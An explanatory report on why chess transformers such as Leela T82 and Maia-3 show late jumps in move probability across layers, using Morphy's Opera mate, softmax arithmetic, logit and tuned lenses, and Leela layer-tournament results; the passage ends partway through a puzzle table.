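# Late Jumps in Move Probability in Chess Transformers: Multi-Move Calculation or a Readout Threshold?

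## Reading a chess network's move choice layer by layer

A chess transformer is a neural network that takes a chess position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. An ordinary chess engine searches variations, often millions of them. A transformer used as a *policy network* chooses moves without an external search program, yet the better ones still beat most amateurs. How they do this is an open question in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

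One way to study how a chess network chooses a move is to stop the forward pass after each layer and decode the unfinished state into move probabilities. In hard tactical positions, the correct move often has a low probability through most of the network, then rises sharply near the end. Such a rise is a *jump* if it happens over one or two layers and is much larger than the change across the other layers. The most obvious explanation, that the network has just calculated the winning line, may be right in some cases, but at least two others fit the same curve. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of how a chess transformer works and what the measuring tools can detect.

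### A mate in two

In the autumn of 1858, in a box at the Paris opera, the American master Paul Morphy played White against the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard, who chose Black's moves together. The chess historian Edward Winter gives the complete score, which ends 16.Qb8+ Nxb8 17.Rd8 mate. Before White's sixteenth move the board looks like this, with capitals for White and N for a knight:

```
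8  . . . . k b . r
7  p . . n . p p p
6  . . . . q . . .
5  . . . . p . B .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . Q . . . . . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  . . K R . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

In FEN, the one-line notation that chess software reads, it is `4kb1r/p2n1ppp/4q3/4p1B1/4P3/1Q6/PPP2PPP/2KR4 w k - 0 16`.

White is already a knight down for two pawns. Morphy's move puts the queen on b8, where the knight on d7 can take it and no white piece can recapture. If you stop calculating there, the game looks lost for White, who has a rook and a bishop against a queen, a rook, a bishop and a knight.

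But Black's only legal move is Nxb8. The queen on b8 gives check along the back rank, and no black piece can reach c8 or d8 to block it. The king cannot move to d8 or e7 because White's bishop on g5 covers both squares. The knight was the only piece between White's rook and d8, so after it captures the queen, the rook can move to d8 with check. The bishop protects the rook, so the king cannot capture it, and the king has no escape square. The rook covers d7, the bishop covers e7, and Black's own pieces occupy f8 and f7.

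A line of best play for both sides, like this one, is called a *principal variation*. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) counts each turn by either player as one move, and so does most later work. Here Qb8+ is the first move, Nxb8 the second and Rd8 the third. Qb8+ is worth playing only because Rd8 follows. A network does *look-ahead* if it represents Rd8 internally and uses that representation to choose Qb8+.

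The network could also find Qb8+ without calculating ahead. The finish is famous enough that players call the pattern the "opera mate", and a network trained on enough games may have learned a rule of thumb that back-rank queen checks tend to be good when a rook and a bishop are aimed at d8. The right move alone is therefore poor evidence of how the network chose it, which is why people examine the network's internal computations.

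### Sixty-four squares and two kinds of layer

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Leela Chess Zero and Maia-3, the two networks this report focuses on, treat each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *Chessformer* and argue that it suits chess because each token can specialise in its own square. Before the first layer, the vector for b8 encodes little beyond the fact that the square is empty. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the square's *residual stream*.

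Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between squares. For every square, an attention head computes a weight for each of the 64 squares on the board. These weights sum to one, and the head uses them to mix in information from those squares. A head's pattern is therefore a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 weights. A layer has many heads running in parallel, each with its own grid, and some grids resemble the moves of a particular piece.

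The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each square's vector separately. Litman (2026) points out in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* that information therefore passes between squares only through attention. For example, a feed-forward layer cannot establish that the bishop on g5 protects d8 until an attention layer has combined information from the two squares. The next feed-forward layer may well compute the conclusion from that combined information. A jump right after an attention layer suggests that information has arrived from another square, but it doesn't show how much earlier layers had already processed that information.

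At the end, the output head turns the 64 finished vectors into a score for every move. From each square's vector it derives one vector for the square as an origin and another for the square as a destination. A move's score is the product of the origin vector of the square the piece leaves and the destination vector of the square where it lands. (Pawn promotions need some extra machinery.)

In the Opera position, the score of Qb8+ is therefore computed only from the vectors for b3 and b8, but the mate happens on d8. If some layer computes that a rook on d8 would give mate and stores the result in the vector for d8, that result can raise the score of Qb8+ only if attention carries it to b3 or b8 before the stack ends.

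### Leela's T82 and Maia-3

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine, and most interpretability work on it has used a version called T82. Maia-3 comes from a group at the University of Toronto. Monroe and colleagues mostly use "Maia-3" for a family of models, but sometimes for only its largest member. In the developers' code repository, *Maia-3*, the name means the family, which is more convenient.

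| | Leela T82 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15 | 8 |
| Numbers in each square's vector | 768 | 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 24 | 8, 16 or 32 |
| Parameters | 95 or 109 million (published counts differ) | 5, 23 or 79 million |
| Training target | how often a search visited each move | the move a human played |
| Input besides the current board | seven preceding positions, castling rights and the like | seven preceding positions, both players' ratings |

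The difference in training matters more than the difference in size. In normal use, Leela's network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of variations from the current position. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning in each position the search reaches, and most of the search's visits go to moves that still look good as it goes deeper. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that training pushes the policy part's probabilities towards the share of visits each move received at the root of the tree. According to Jenner and colleagues, T82 learned from an earlier Leela network's searches rather than its own, but training still rewarded it for producing in one pass what a search needed many passes to find. This favours internal calculation, if 15 layers can do that. On the Opera position, a search would find the mate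 almost at once, so the ideal output for Qb8+ is presumably close to 100%.

Maia-3, by contrast, predicts the moves humans play. Monroe and colleagues trained it on blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, resampled so that weak and strong players counted equally. The network also receives both players' ratings. It represents each rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5,000, so a user can set the skill level. The largest model predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time, and the smallest does so 55.4% of the time.

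Maia-3's probability for Qb8+ should thus match the share of players at a given rating who would find the move in a blitz game. That share might be quite low for beginners, in which case a low probability would be a good forecast. A jump in a move's probability in Maia-3 is a change in its prediction of what people will play. Strong moves are often popular, but training does not require the network to distinguish the two.

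Maia-3 also has what its developers call a geometric attention bias. The network compresses the whole board into a short vector, which it uses to generate a 64-by-64 grid of numbers for each head. It adds this grid to the attention scores before they become weights. In one example from *Chessformer*, the grid favours squares a rook's move away from the rook, while ordinary attention favours important pieces, and together they single out a pinned knight. T82 has a similar component called Smolgen. In both networks, changing one square can therefore alter the attention between two other squares, which matters when interpreting experiments that edit a position.

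Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned T82 to work without any history because they wanted to give it altered positions, and inventing seven plausible earlier boards for each one would have been hard. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original version, with the real histories of the games. The two versions play about equally well, but the two papers' results do not come from exactly the same network.

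### The measuring tools

The output head gives each legal move a raw score, called its *logit*. The *softmax* function converts these logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. A single logit means little on its own, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. When a move's probability rises, we can't tell from the probability alone whether the move's own logit rose or the logits of other moves fell.

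Many experiments instead report *log-odds*, defined for a probability p as ln(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about −2.9 at 5% and about +2.9 at 95%. They are better than raw percentages for comparing an effect on an unlikely move with an effect on a likely one. But a move's log-odds still depend on the rival moves, and they don't show which layer or square produced a change.

The *logit lens* makes these jumps visible. It uses the network's own output head to decode the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if all later layers added nothing. Litman applies it to Maia-3 twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part, which also separates their contributions.

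T82 needs a modified version because it rescales every square's vector after each attention and feed-forward step, and its output head was trained on vectors that had been through every rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of the later layers to zero but keep the rescaling. They dropped certain constants that the rescaling steps add, and found that keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so this choice, at least, does not account for the curves.

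The lens shows how the output head would rate the moves if the forward pass ended early. A move can get a low rating even if the network already has the relevant information, because that information may be in a form the head cannot use yet, or on a square the head does not read for that move, as with d8 and Qb8+. The method also assumes that early and late layers encode information in roughly the same way. A variant called the tuned lens relaxes this assumption by training a small translator for each layer. However, the translators are trained to match the network's final output, so they tend to reduce the disagreements between middle and final layers that one might want to study.

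A *probe* is a small model trained to read one given fact directly from the network's internal state, such as the square on which the third move will land. An accurate probe shows that the fact can be recovered at that layer, but not that the network uses it. The probe might also compute the fact itself instead of reading it. Jenner and colleagues check for this by training the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, which has learned nothing, and comparing the two accuracies.

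Finding out what the network uses requires intervening on it. *Activation patching* does this with two positions that differ in one detail. In the Opera position, for example, moving White's bishop from g5 to e3 means it no longer covers d8 or e7, so Qb8+ just loses the queen. The researcher runs the network on both positions and stores the internal states, then runs it on the original position again, replacing the vector for one square at one layer, say d8 after layer 10, with the corresponding vector from the altered position. If the log-odds of Qb8+ fall sharply, the output depended on something in the d8 vector at that layer.

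The choice of alteration matters a lot. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes for each position and kept those that turned Leela away from its preferred move but hardly affected a much weaker network. The idea is that a crude change, such as a pawn that attacks the landing square, also upsets simple rules of thumb, so it would reveal nothing specific to look-ahead. Patching can show that the output depends on the difference between the two boards' activations at one place in the network, but not what that difference encodes or which layer computed it.

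*Ablation* is a blunter method in which the researcher removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero, and measures the effect. The component can be a whole layer, a head, or one of the 4,096 attention weights in a head's grid, such as the one that sets how much b8 draws on d8. T82 has about 1.5 million such weights in a single pass, so a large effect from deleting one is striking. A large effect shows that the intact network relied on the component in that position, but not what the component contributes. A small effect does not prove that the component contributed nothing, because another component may have compensated for its removal.

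Patching and ablation are the strongest of these tools, but people can still misread their results. By the third part of his series on Maia-3, Litman had found that his earlier causal evidence gave a "spurious picture" of what one attention head does.

### Three explanations of a jump

To take an example with made-up numbers, suppose the logit lens gives Qb8+ a probability of 3% after each of the first twelve layers of T82 and 85% after the final layer. What happened in the last three layers?

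On the *multi-move calculation explanation*, those layers calculated that the knight has to take, that this opens the d-file, and that the rook then gives mate, and Qb8+ rose as a result. Someone examining the state after layer 12 with a perfect instrument would not have found the result of that calculation.

The *late transfer explanation* is that the network did the calculation before the jump. By layer 10, say, it already had a representation of the rook mating on d8, but this was stored at d8, where it could not affect the score of Qb8+. The jump came when attention moved it to b8 or b3. A perfect instrument would have detected the result well before the logit lens showed any change.

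According to the *readout threshold explanation*, even the transfer may have been over long before the jump. The signal favouring Qb8+ would already have been on the right squares, or growing there by similar steps from layer to layer, while other moves still scored higher. Softmax gives almost no probability to a move that scores far below its rivals, so a steady increase in the move's score produces a sudden rise in its probability once it catches up with them. In that case the jump comes from softmax, and the layers where it appears need not have done anything unusual.

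Only the first of these explanations requires calculation at the jump, but none of them rules out that the network calculated at some point. Late transfer requires an earlier result, which may have come from look-ahead. The readout threshold explanation works whether the signal came from a learned rule of thumb about back-rank checks or from a represented line of play. So proof of look-ahead somewhere in the network would not show which explanation is correct for a given jump, and finding that a jump is a threshold effect would not be evidence against look-ahead.

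More than one explanation can apply to the same jump. An attention layer might bring a finished result to b8 and raise the logit of Qb8+ by a moderate amount, which softmax then magnifies into most of the visible rise. Or attention might deliver one missing fact, that the bishop protects d8, and the feed-forward layer right after it might complete the inference. Whether to call that transfer or calculation is partly a matter of taste. Different jumps may also have different causes. T82 and Maia-3 differ in depth and in what they learned to predict, and even within one network a queen sacrifice may reach the output through different steps than a simple recapture does.

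## How a probability can jump when little new has been calculated

The readout threshold explanation depends on arithmetic, and a few invented numbers are enough to show how it works. The four examples below are illustrations, not measurements of any network. They give the correct move 29 rivals, each with a logit of 0, except that the last example has to let one rival change. (White has 46 legal moves in the Opera position. Using 45 rivals would lower the probabilities a little and leave the shape of the curves much the same.)

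### Equal steps through a softmax

Suppose every layer adds 1 to the logit of Qb8+. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a logit of z gives Qb8+ a probability of e^z/(e^z + 29).

| Logit of Qb8+ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 9% | 20% | 41% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Log-odds | −3.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

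Each layer adds the same amount to z, but the probability rises by 24 percentage points when z goes from 3 to 4 and by only 5 when z goes from 0 to 1. The log-odds rise linearly because, with these rivals, they equal z − ln 29, or about z − 3.4.

A lower starting point makes the probability curve more misleading. If a move's logit starts at −9 and each of 15 layers adds 1, its probability stays at or below 3% for the first nine layers, then climbs to 93% over the last six. On an ordinary plot, the network appears to have found the move late.

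Softmax can't fully explain these jumps, though, because going from 10% to 90% always takes about 4.4 units of log-odds, so a move that does it in one layer gained 4.4 on its rivals in that layer. In the invented curve used earlier, Qb8+ has 3% after each of the first twelve layers of T82 and 85% after the fifteenth, so its log-odds rise by 5.2 in three layers. If the climb had been steady, the probability after the ninth layer would have been about 0.02% rather than 3%. Those two values are almost indistinguishable on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, which is a good reason to check the log-odds before concluding that a rise was sudden.

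### Two squares multiplied together

The curve can also bend before softmax. In the output head that Monroe and colleagues describe, a move's logit is the scaled dot product of an origin vector and a destination vector. The head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by a constant, so the logit depends on a product of two quantities that may both be growing.

Suppose a signal develops on b3 that the queen should leave, and another develops on b8 that a queen should land there. Both grow in equal steps from zero to full strength, at which point the move's logit is 8.

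| Strength of each signal | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Qb8+ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Probability | 3% | 5% | 20% | 76% | 99% |
| Log-odds | −3.4 | −2.9 | −1.4 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

In this example, the increase is still uneven when measured in log-odds. The steps are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the final layer appears to have done seven times as much as the first, even though it did the same amount on each square as the first layer did.

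The example is closer to late transfer when the two signals develop at different times. If the signal on b3 has been at full strength since layer 5 but the signal on b8 is still zero, the logit is 0, and the lens doesn't show that one signal is already in place. When attention then fills in b8 in a single layer, the probability jumps from 3% to 99%. Because the logit depends on the product of the two signals, deleting either one removes all 8 logits, so effects measured one square at a time add up to twice the total.

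Real heads are more complicated than this. They multiply vectors of several hundred numbers, and some of the products lower the logit. T82 also has a nonlinear step that Maia-3 lacks. According to Sandmann and colleagues, T82's head passes every square's vector through a small shared network before deriving the origin and destination vectors. A square's signal can therefore double without doubling its contribution to the product.

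### A signal that turns

In the first two examples the signal grew, but a signal can also stay the same size and change direction. It raises a move's logit only to the extent that it points along the direction the head reads for that move, so a signal of length 4 at angle θ to that direction adds 4 cos θ to the logit.

| Angle to the readout direction | 90° | 85° | 80° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
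| Logit of Qb8+ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 3.76 |
| Probability | 3% | 5% | 6% | 60% |

A good probe would detect this signal equally well after all four layers, but the logit lens shows almost nothing after the first three and then a jump of more than 50 percentage points after the fourth. In a chess network, the readout direction isn't fixed, because the origin vector at b3 determines which direction at b8 counts towards Qb8+. The angle between the signal and the readout direction could therefore shrink because b3 changed, even if the signal at b8 did not.

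Signals that the output head can't read occur in practice. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of why language models miscount, compared probes for the count with the logit lens. The probes did better by a factor of about 2.4 at the point where the model was about to answer, and by a factor of about 4 on average over the counted items. The cosine between the count probe's direction and the output directions was 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees and no better than chance. For a probe trained on the word the model was about to produce, the cosine was 0.115, or about 83 degrees. Evidently even information that the model does use can lie more than 80 degrees from the readout in a space with so many dimensions, so the 20 degrees in the table is unrealistically small. In the counting case, the model gave the wrong number even though the information was there.

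### A rival that falls

In the last example, the logit of Qb8+ stays at 4, and the logits of 28 rival moves stay at 0. The remaining rival is Qxe6+, which trades queens and leaves White a knight down. Suppose its logit starts at 8, because captures are often good, and later layers lower it to 6, 4, 2 and 0. The probability of Qb8+ then rises from 2% to 11%, 40%, 61% and then 65%.

Log-odds again don't help, because they depend on the rival moves, but comparing moves in pairs does. The gap between Qb8+ and Qxe6+ goes from −4 to +4, while the gap between Qb8+ and each of the other 28 moves stays at 4. The change is therefore in how the network treats the queen trade, Qxe6+. The network might have calculated something about that trade (for instance, that after Qxe6+ fxe6 White has only two pawns for the knight), but this would not be calculation about Qb8+, the move whose curve jumped.

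### Dating a jump with a cutoff

Researchers often summarise a curve by the first layer at which a score passes a fixed value. This method picks out a layer whether or not anything unusual happened there. Litman's work on Maia-3 uses a cutoff of +2.5 logits. In the steady climb in the first table, that cutoff would pick out the layer that raises the logit from 2 to 3, though that layer does no more than its neighbours. A probability cutoff of 10% would pick out the step from 1 to 2, and one of 90% the step from 5 to 6.

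A move's rank can also jump after a small change, because the first layer at which the move comes top is the layer where it overtakes its best rival. Averaging, by contrast, can hide jumps. If moves like Qb8+ jump at layer 11 in some positions and at layer 14 in others, the average over many positions rises smoothly even though the probability jumped in each one.

### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens handles changes in direction worst, because it applies the final layer's output head to a state the head was not trained on. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, points out that later layers can also overwrite a prediction the lens shows. The lens can give false alarms too, because it ranks words by a dot product, which favours words with long output vectors. In one example from *Contrastive Projection* (2026), "fried" ranked first after layer 5 of the language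 model Phi-2, although its alignment was below what a random vector could reach by chance.

The best-known fix is the tuned lens, introduced by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They first showed that the plain lens could fail badly on language models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input word in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction at most layers differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family differed by less than 0.01 bits.

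They trace the failures to two causes. The plain lens replaces the output of all later layers with zero, but the average output may be far from zero, and the network may depend on that average. The network may also encode the same feature differently at different depths, so that a head built for the final layer decodes earlier layers incorrectly.

The tuned lens therefore learns a translator for each layer. It replaces the state h with Ah + b before decoding, where the matrix A changes the coordinates and the vector b stands in for the missing average. Each translator starts as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged. Training then adjusts the translator, but not the network, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the decoded prediction and the model's final output. The decoded predictions were less biased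 and closer to the final output at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also removed from the model's states the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

The choice of lens can greatly change when a computation appears to happen. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a language model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". The relevant machinery appears only at layers 9 to 11 with the plain lens, but becomes visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens. Someone relying on the plain lens alone would have concluded that the computation happened late.

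A translator that works on each square's vector separately could correct the turning signal in the third example. However, it could not move a result from d8 to b8, so the probability would still jump if the model transferred that result late.

### The trouble with training on the final answer

A translator trained to match the final output tends to hide disagreements between layers. If the state after layer 12 favours a queen sacrifice and the last layers switch to a quiet move, training rewards the translator for using any information in that state that predicts the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues chose not to use learned decoders because they wanted to study these disagreements.

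The same problem affects estimates of the layer at which the network selects a move. A tuned lens's translator could learn that a certain arrangement of pieces usually ends in Qb8+ and decode that move several layers before the network has selected it. The tuned lens can therefore make the selection look earlier than it was, whereas the plain lens tends to make it look later.

There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) compared several lenses on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. It found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output and was less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting internal computation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same criticism, but it cites the Anthropic work as its evidence, so it adds no independent support. *How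 Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether the tuned lens is faithful in early layers, where it mostly shows very common words, and concluded that these readings do reflect what the early layers contain. The two results are compatible, because a reading can draw on real information in a layer and still skip the step the network was computing.

A linear translator doesn't recover everything either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that a tuned lens did little to decode function vectors, which make a language model perform a given task when researchers add them to its internal state. In the most improved model, the share of decoded words that matched a correct answer rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. This counts against the hypothesis that the vectors hold the answer in rotated coordinates, as in the third example, because a tuned lens should then have revealed it. *Predicting Where Steering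 Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the tuned lens detected information earlier than the plain lens, but a gap remained between linear and nonlinear detection. For image inputs, *LatentLens* (2026) reports an improvement of 1.8 percentage points in one of four model combinations and worse results in the other three.

Anthropic's replacement is the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the state at one layer alters the final-layer state, averages this over a thousand prompts, and uses the resulting matrix J to translate the earlier state into final-layer terms. The plain logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Because J is computed from measured effects and not fitted to the model's predictions, it isn't rewarded for predicting the output early. When researchers told the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated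 sentence, the lens showed "nine", then "seven", and then, in the final layers, the next piece of the sentence. The method also takes little compute. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports reasonable results from ten short prompts and favors the Jacobian lens over the logit lens in practice.

For late jumps, though, the gain may be modest, because the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of the language models that Anthropic studied. In chess, an average over many positions would also probably lose the connection between d8 and b8, since what happens on d8 matters to b8 in the Opera position but not in most others.

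### Thirty normalisations in Leela

The plain lens makes most sense for a pre-norm transformer, which normalises a copy of the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step and adds the step's output to the original. The stream is therefore a running sum, and stopping early leaves out the later terms. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens mainly for pre-norm transformers too.

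T82 is a post-norm network. It adds each step's output to the stream and then normalises the total:

h′ = LayerNorm(αh + attention(h))

h″ = LayerNorm(αh′ + feed-forward(h′))

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a square's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by its own learned scale and adds a learned constant. With two normalisations in each of 15 layers, T82 does this 30 times, and each time it rescales everything that earlier layers wrote. The learned scales can add up to a lot. After layer 5 there are 20 normalisations to go, and a number with a scale of 1.1 at every one of them ends up nearly seven times as large, relative to a number with a scale of 1. (Those scales are invented too.)

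The factor α comes from DeepNorm, a scheme that keeps deep post-norm networks stable in training. For N layers, α equals (2N)^¼, about 2.34 for T82, and gives the existing stream more weight than the new output at each step.

The modified lens of Sandmann and colleagues sets the later outputs to zero but keeps the normalisations. Each normalisation recomputes its average and standard deviation from the truncated state, because the values from a full run would belong to a different vector. Once the outputs are zero, α makes no difference, since multiplying a vector by 2.34 doesn't change the result of normalising it.

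This treats layer 5's contribution much as the full network would, which is the argument for the method, but the early states are still not natural inputs for the output head. Normalisation also brings a state to a standard size however little the network has computed, so the decoded probabilities may look confident even in early layers. For a signal to grow in T82, it must take up a larger share of a vector whose overall size is roughly fixed, so other parts of the vector must shrink.

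Sandmann and colleagues' lens uses all 64 squares at once to score the full list of moves, but the score of any single ordinary move depends on only two of them. They see using all 64 at once as an advantage over language models, where the lens usually decodes one word position at a time.

### Turning a signal is work too

Someone who thinks the network calculates late can fairly reply that, apart from rescaling, a transformer layer can change the residual stream only by adding to it. To turn a signal of length 4 from 80 degrees to 20 degrees, a layer has to add a vector that is also of length 4, so it seems odd to say that the layer has computed nothing.

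Some researchers do describe late layers this way. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, excludes the last two layers from one of its analyses because attention there supposedly reflects "output formation rather than reasoning computation". The paper takes this view from earlier work without testing it, and says its main claim doesn't depend on the exclusion.

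*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) directly tests whether late layers turn an existing answer towards the output or write a new one. Oskin trained nine copies of a 12-layer language model, whose vectors have 768 numbers like T82's, and analysed the five that trained successfully. Between layers 8 and 11, he looked for the single rotation that best mapped the earlier states onto the later ones. It accounted for 38% of the change, and 64% of the later state was new content that no rotation could supply. The vectors also became 1.74 times as long, which rotation cannot do. As a check, Oskin inserted a rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it completely.

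In these models, late layers mostly add the answer. The last few feed-forward layers wrote nearly all of it, and the final one wrote about a third. Oskin also notes that no decoder of the residual stream could have shown this, because the final state is the same whether the network added the answer or rotated it into place. These are small pre-norm models that predict words, so the result may not carry over to chess. Even if it does, a layer that writes an answer has not necessarily worked it out. A feed-forward layer may write "Qb8+ is good" in a form the output head can read because an earlier layer had already recorded, in another form, that the rook mates on d8.

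The late layers do compute something, and the disagreement is about what. In the Opera position, they might reformat an existing evaluation, in the same way for every position, so that it can be read out. They might compare Qb8+ with Qxe6+ after earlier layers have assessed both. Or they might work out for the first time that after Qb8+ Nxb8 the rook mates on d8. Any of these could raise the probability of Qb8+ from 3% to 85% in the last three layers, but only finding the mate would count as multi-move calculation.

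## Leela Chess Zero: playing strength that rises sharply in the last layers

The examples so far used invented numbers, but Sandmann and colleagues measured real curves in T82 by using each layer's output to play chess. Their adapted lens gives a probability for each legal move after any layer, which is enough to play a game. T82 yields 16 players: one decoded from the input, before attention has moved any information between squares, and one decoded after each of the 15 layers. They number the layers 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last, and the player decoded after layer 14 is the full network.

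### A tournament between layers

In the main tournament, every player always chose its most probable move. Each pair played 400 games, taking both colours in 200 standard openings. Another Leela policy network, with its rating fixed at 2292, joined as a seventeenth player to anchor the scale. The chess engine Stockfish ended a game once its evaluation put one side ahead by the equivalent of 13 pawns. The results are Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

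| Decoded after layer | Elo | Gain over the player before |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | |
| 0 | 609 | +258 |
| 1 | 655 | +46 |
| 2 | 730 | +75 |
| 3 | 832 | +102 |
| 4 | 908 | +76 |
| 5 | 993 | +85 |
| 6 | 997 | +4 |
| 7 | 1028 | +31 |
| 8 | 1030 | +2 |
| 9 | 1055 | +25 |
| 10 | 1082 | +27 |
| 11 | 1117 | +35 |
| 12 | 1356 | +239 |
| 13 | 1670 | +314 |
| 14 (full) | 2268 | +598 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide this climb into three phases. Strength grows by about 107 points per layer up to layer 5, then by only 18 per layer up to layer 10, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way on each rating. The remaining four layers add 1,186 points. The paper starts the late phase at layer 11, but that layer adds only 35 points, and several of the paper's other measures turn at layer 12. The steep part is the last three layers, which account for 60% of the whole rise from 351 to 2268.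 Layer 14 alone adds 598 points, enough for the full network to score about 97% against the player decoded one layer earlier.

The size of the last step depends on the set-up. It was 533 points in an earlier run with half as many games, and 248 points in a second tournament where the players sampled their moves from the decoded probabilities. Sampling makes every player blunder occasionally, which narrows the rating gaps, but the plateau in the middle and the late climb remained.

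A tournament among 16 closely related players might give distorted ratings, so Sandmann and colleagues also entered the players as bots on the chess site Lichess. In blitz games, the layer 11 bot was rated about 950, the layer 13 bot 1,500 to 1,600, and the full network 2,100 to 2,300. The paper gives two sets of ratings, which differ somewhat. Playing strength therefore also rose in the late layers against outside opponents, although the evidence is limited because Lichess let the bots play only other bots and the weaker ones kept meeting the same few opponents.

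### Puzzles and a ratio of 24.8

The players also tried 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly winning line. A player solved a puzzle only if its top choice was right on all of its turns. Deeper layers solved more puzzles at every level of difficulty, and the improvement was fastest at the end. Sandmann and colleagues report that the solve rate on the harder puzzles rose about 24.8 times as fast per layer in the late phase as in the middle phase.

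The 24.8-fold ratio makes the late rise look more dramatic than it is, because the middle phase is almost flat. If the solve rate on hard puzzles rose by 0.1 percentage points per layer in the middle phase (an invented figure), a rate 24.8 times as fast would be about 2.5 points per layer. The same is true of the tournament ratings, which rise about 17 times as much per layer in the late phase as in the middle phase, but less than three times as much as in the early phase.

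The scoring rule also steepens the curve. Suppose a puzzle needs three correct moves, and a player's chance of finding each one rises in equal steps over three layers, from 30% to 60% to 90%. If the three chances are independent, the player's chance of solving the puzzle rises from 3% to 22% to 73%, so the second increase is almost three times as large as the first. A full game requires even more correct moves. A player who blunders on 5% of moves gets through 40 moves without a blunder 13% of the time, while one who blunders on 1% does so 67% of the time. The two players may choose the same move in nearly every position and still be hundreds of Elo points apart.

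A sharp rise in playing strength doesn't require an equally sharp rise in how well the network evaluates each position. The late layers do improve the choice of move, but neither Elo nor the solve rate measures that improvement linearly.

### Move order and entropy

Another set of measurements compares each layer's policy with the final one on 10,000 positions from games between computers. Kendall's τ measures how closely the two policies' rankings of the moves agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median τ is negative in early layers and stays low until about layer 12, where it rises sharply. The median entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, hardly changes from layer to layer.

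Together, these results show that in the typical position the late layers do more than amplify an existing preference. If the middle layers already ranked the moves as the final output does, and the late layers only multiplied all the logits by a growing factor, the top move's probability would still rise sharply at the end. But the ranking would also match the final one throughout, and the entropy would fall. Neither happens in the typical position. The tournament result supports the same conclusion. When a player always picks its top move, greater confidence in that move doesn't change how it plays, so layer 14 must change the top move fairly often to produce the 598-point gain.

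The results don't rule out the readout threshold explanation in general. A move whose logit climbs steadily will change the ranking as it overtakes its rivals one after another. The policy can be as concentrated on a rival before the move takes the lead as it is on the move afterward. If the move takes the lead at different layers in different positions, the median entropy can stay flat throughout.

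Both measures also have weaknesses. Sandmann and colleagues take the steady entropy as a sign that the intermediate policies reflect meaningful preferences, but normalisation can produce a policy that strongly favours a few moves even from a misread state. The weakness of τ is that it counts each pair of moves equally. In the paper's example puzzles, the final policies give nearly every rejected move between 0.2% and 0.4%, so the order among those moves means very little. Restricting the comparison to moves that had been in the top five at some layer gave nearly the same curve, but this only partly addresses the problem, because many of those moves also end up in that narrow range.

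The median probability of the network's final preferred move also rises more gradually than one might expect from the Elo ratings. It is near zero in the first layers, grows roughly linearly until about layer 12, and then grows faster. At every layer, that move already has a probability of 60% to 80% or more in some positions. Late jumps are common in T82, but they don't occur in every position.

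### Following the winning move through six puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues report the probability of every legal move after every layer for six puzzles that T82 solves, so anyone can convert the probabilities to log-odds and check whether the jumps remain.

In one of them, White sacrifices the queen with Qe8+, Black has to take it, and a rook recaptures with mate. These are the values for Qe8+ from layer 5 onwards, with log-odds computed from the printed probabilities.

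| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 16% | 16% | 22% | 59% |
| Log-odds | −7.6 | −4.5 | −5.4 | −3.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

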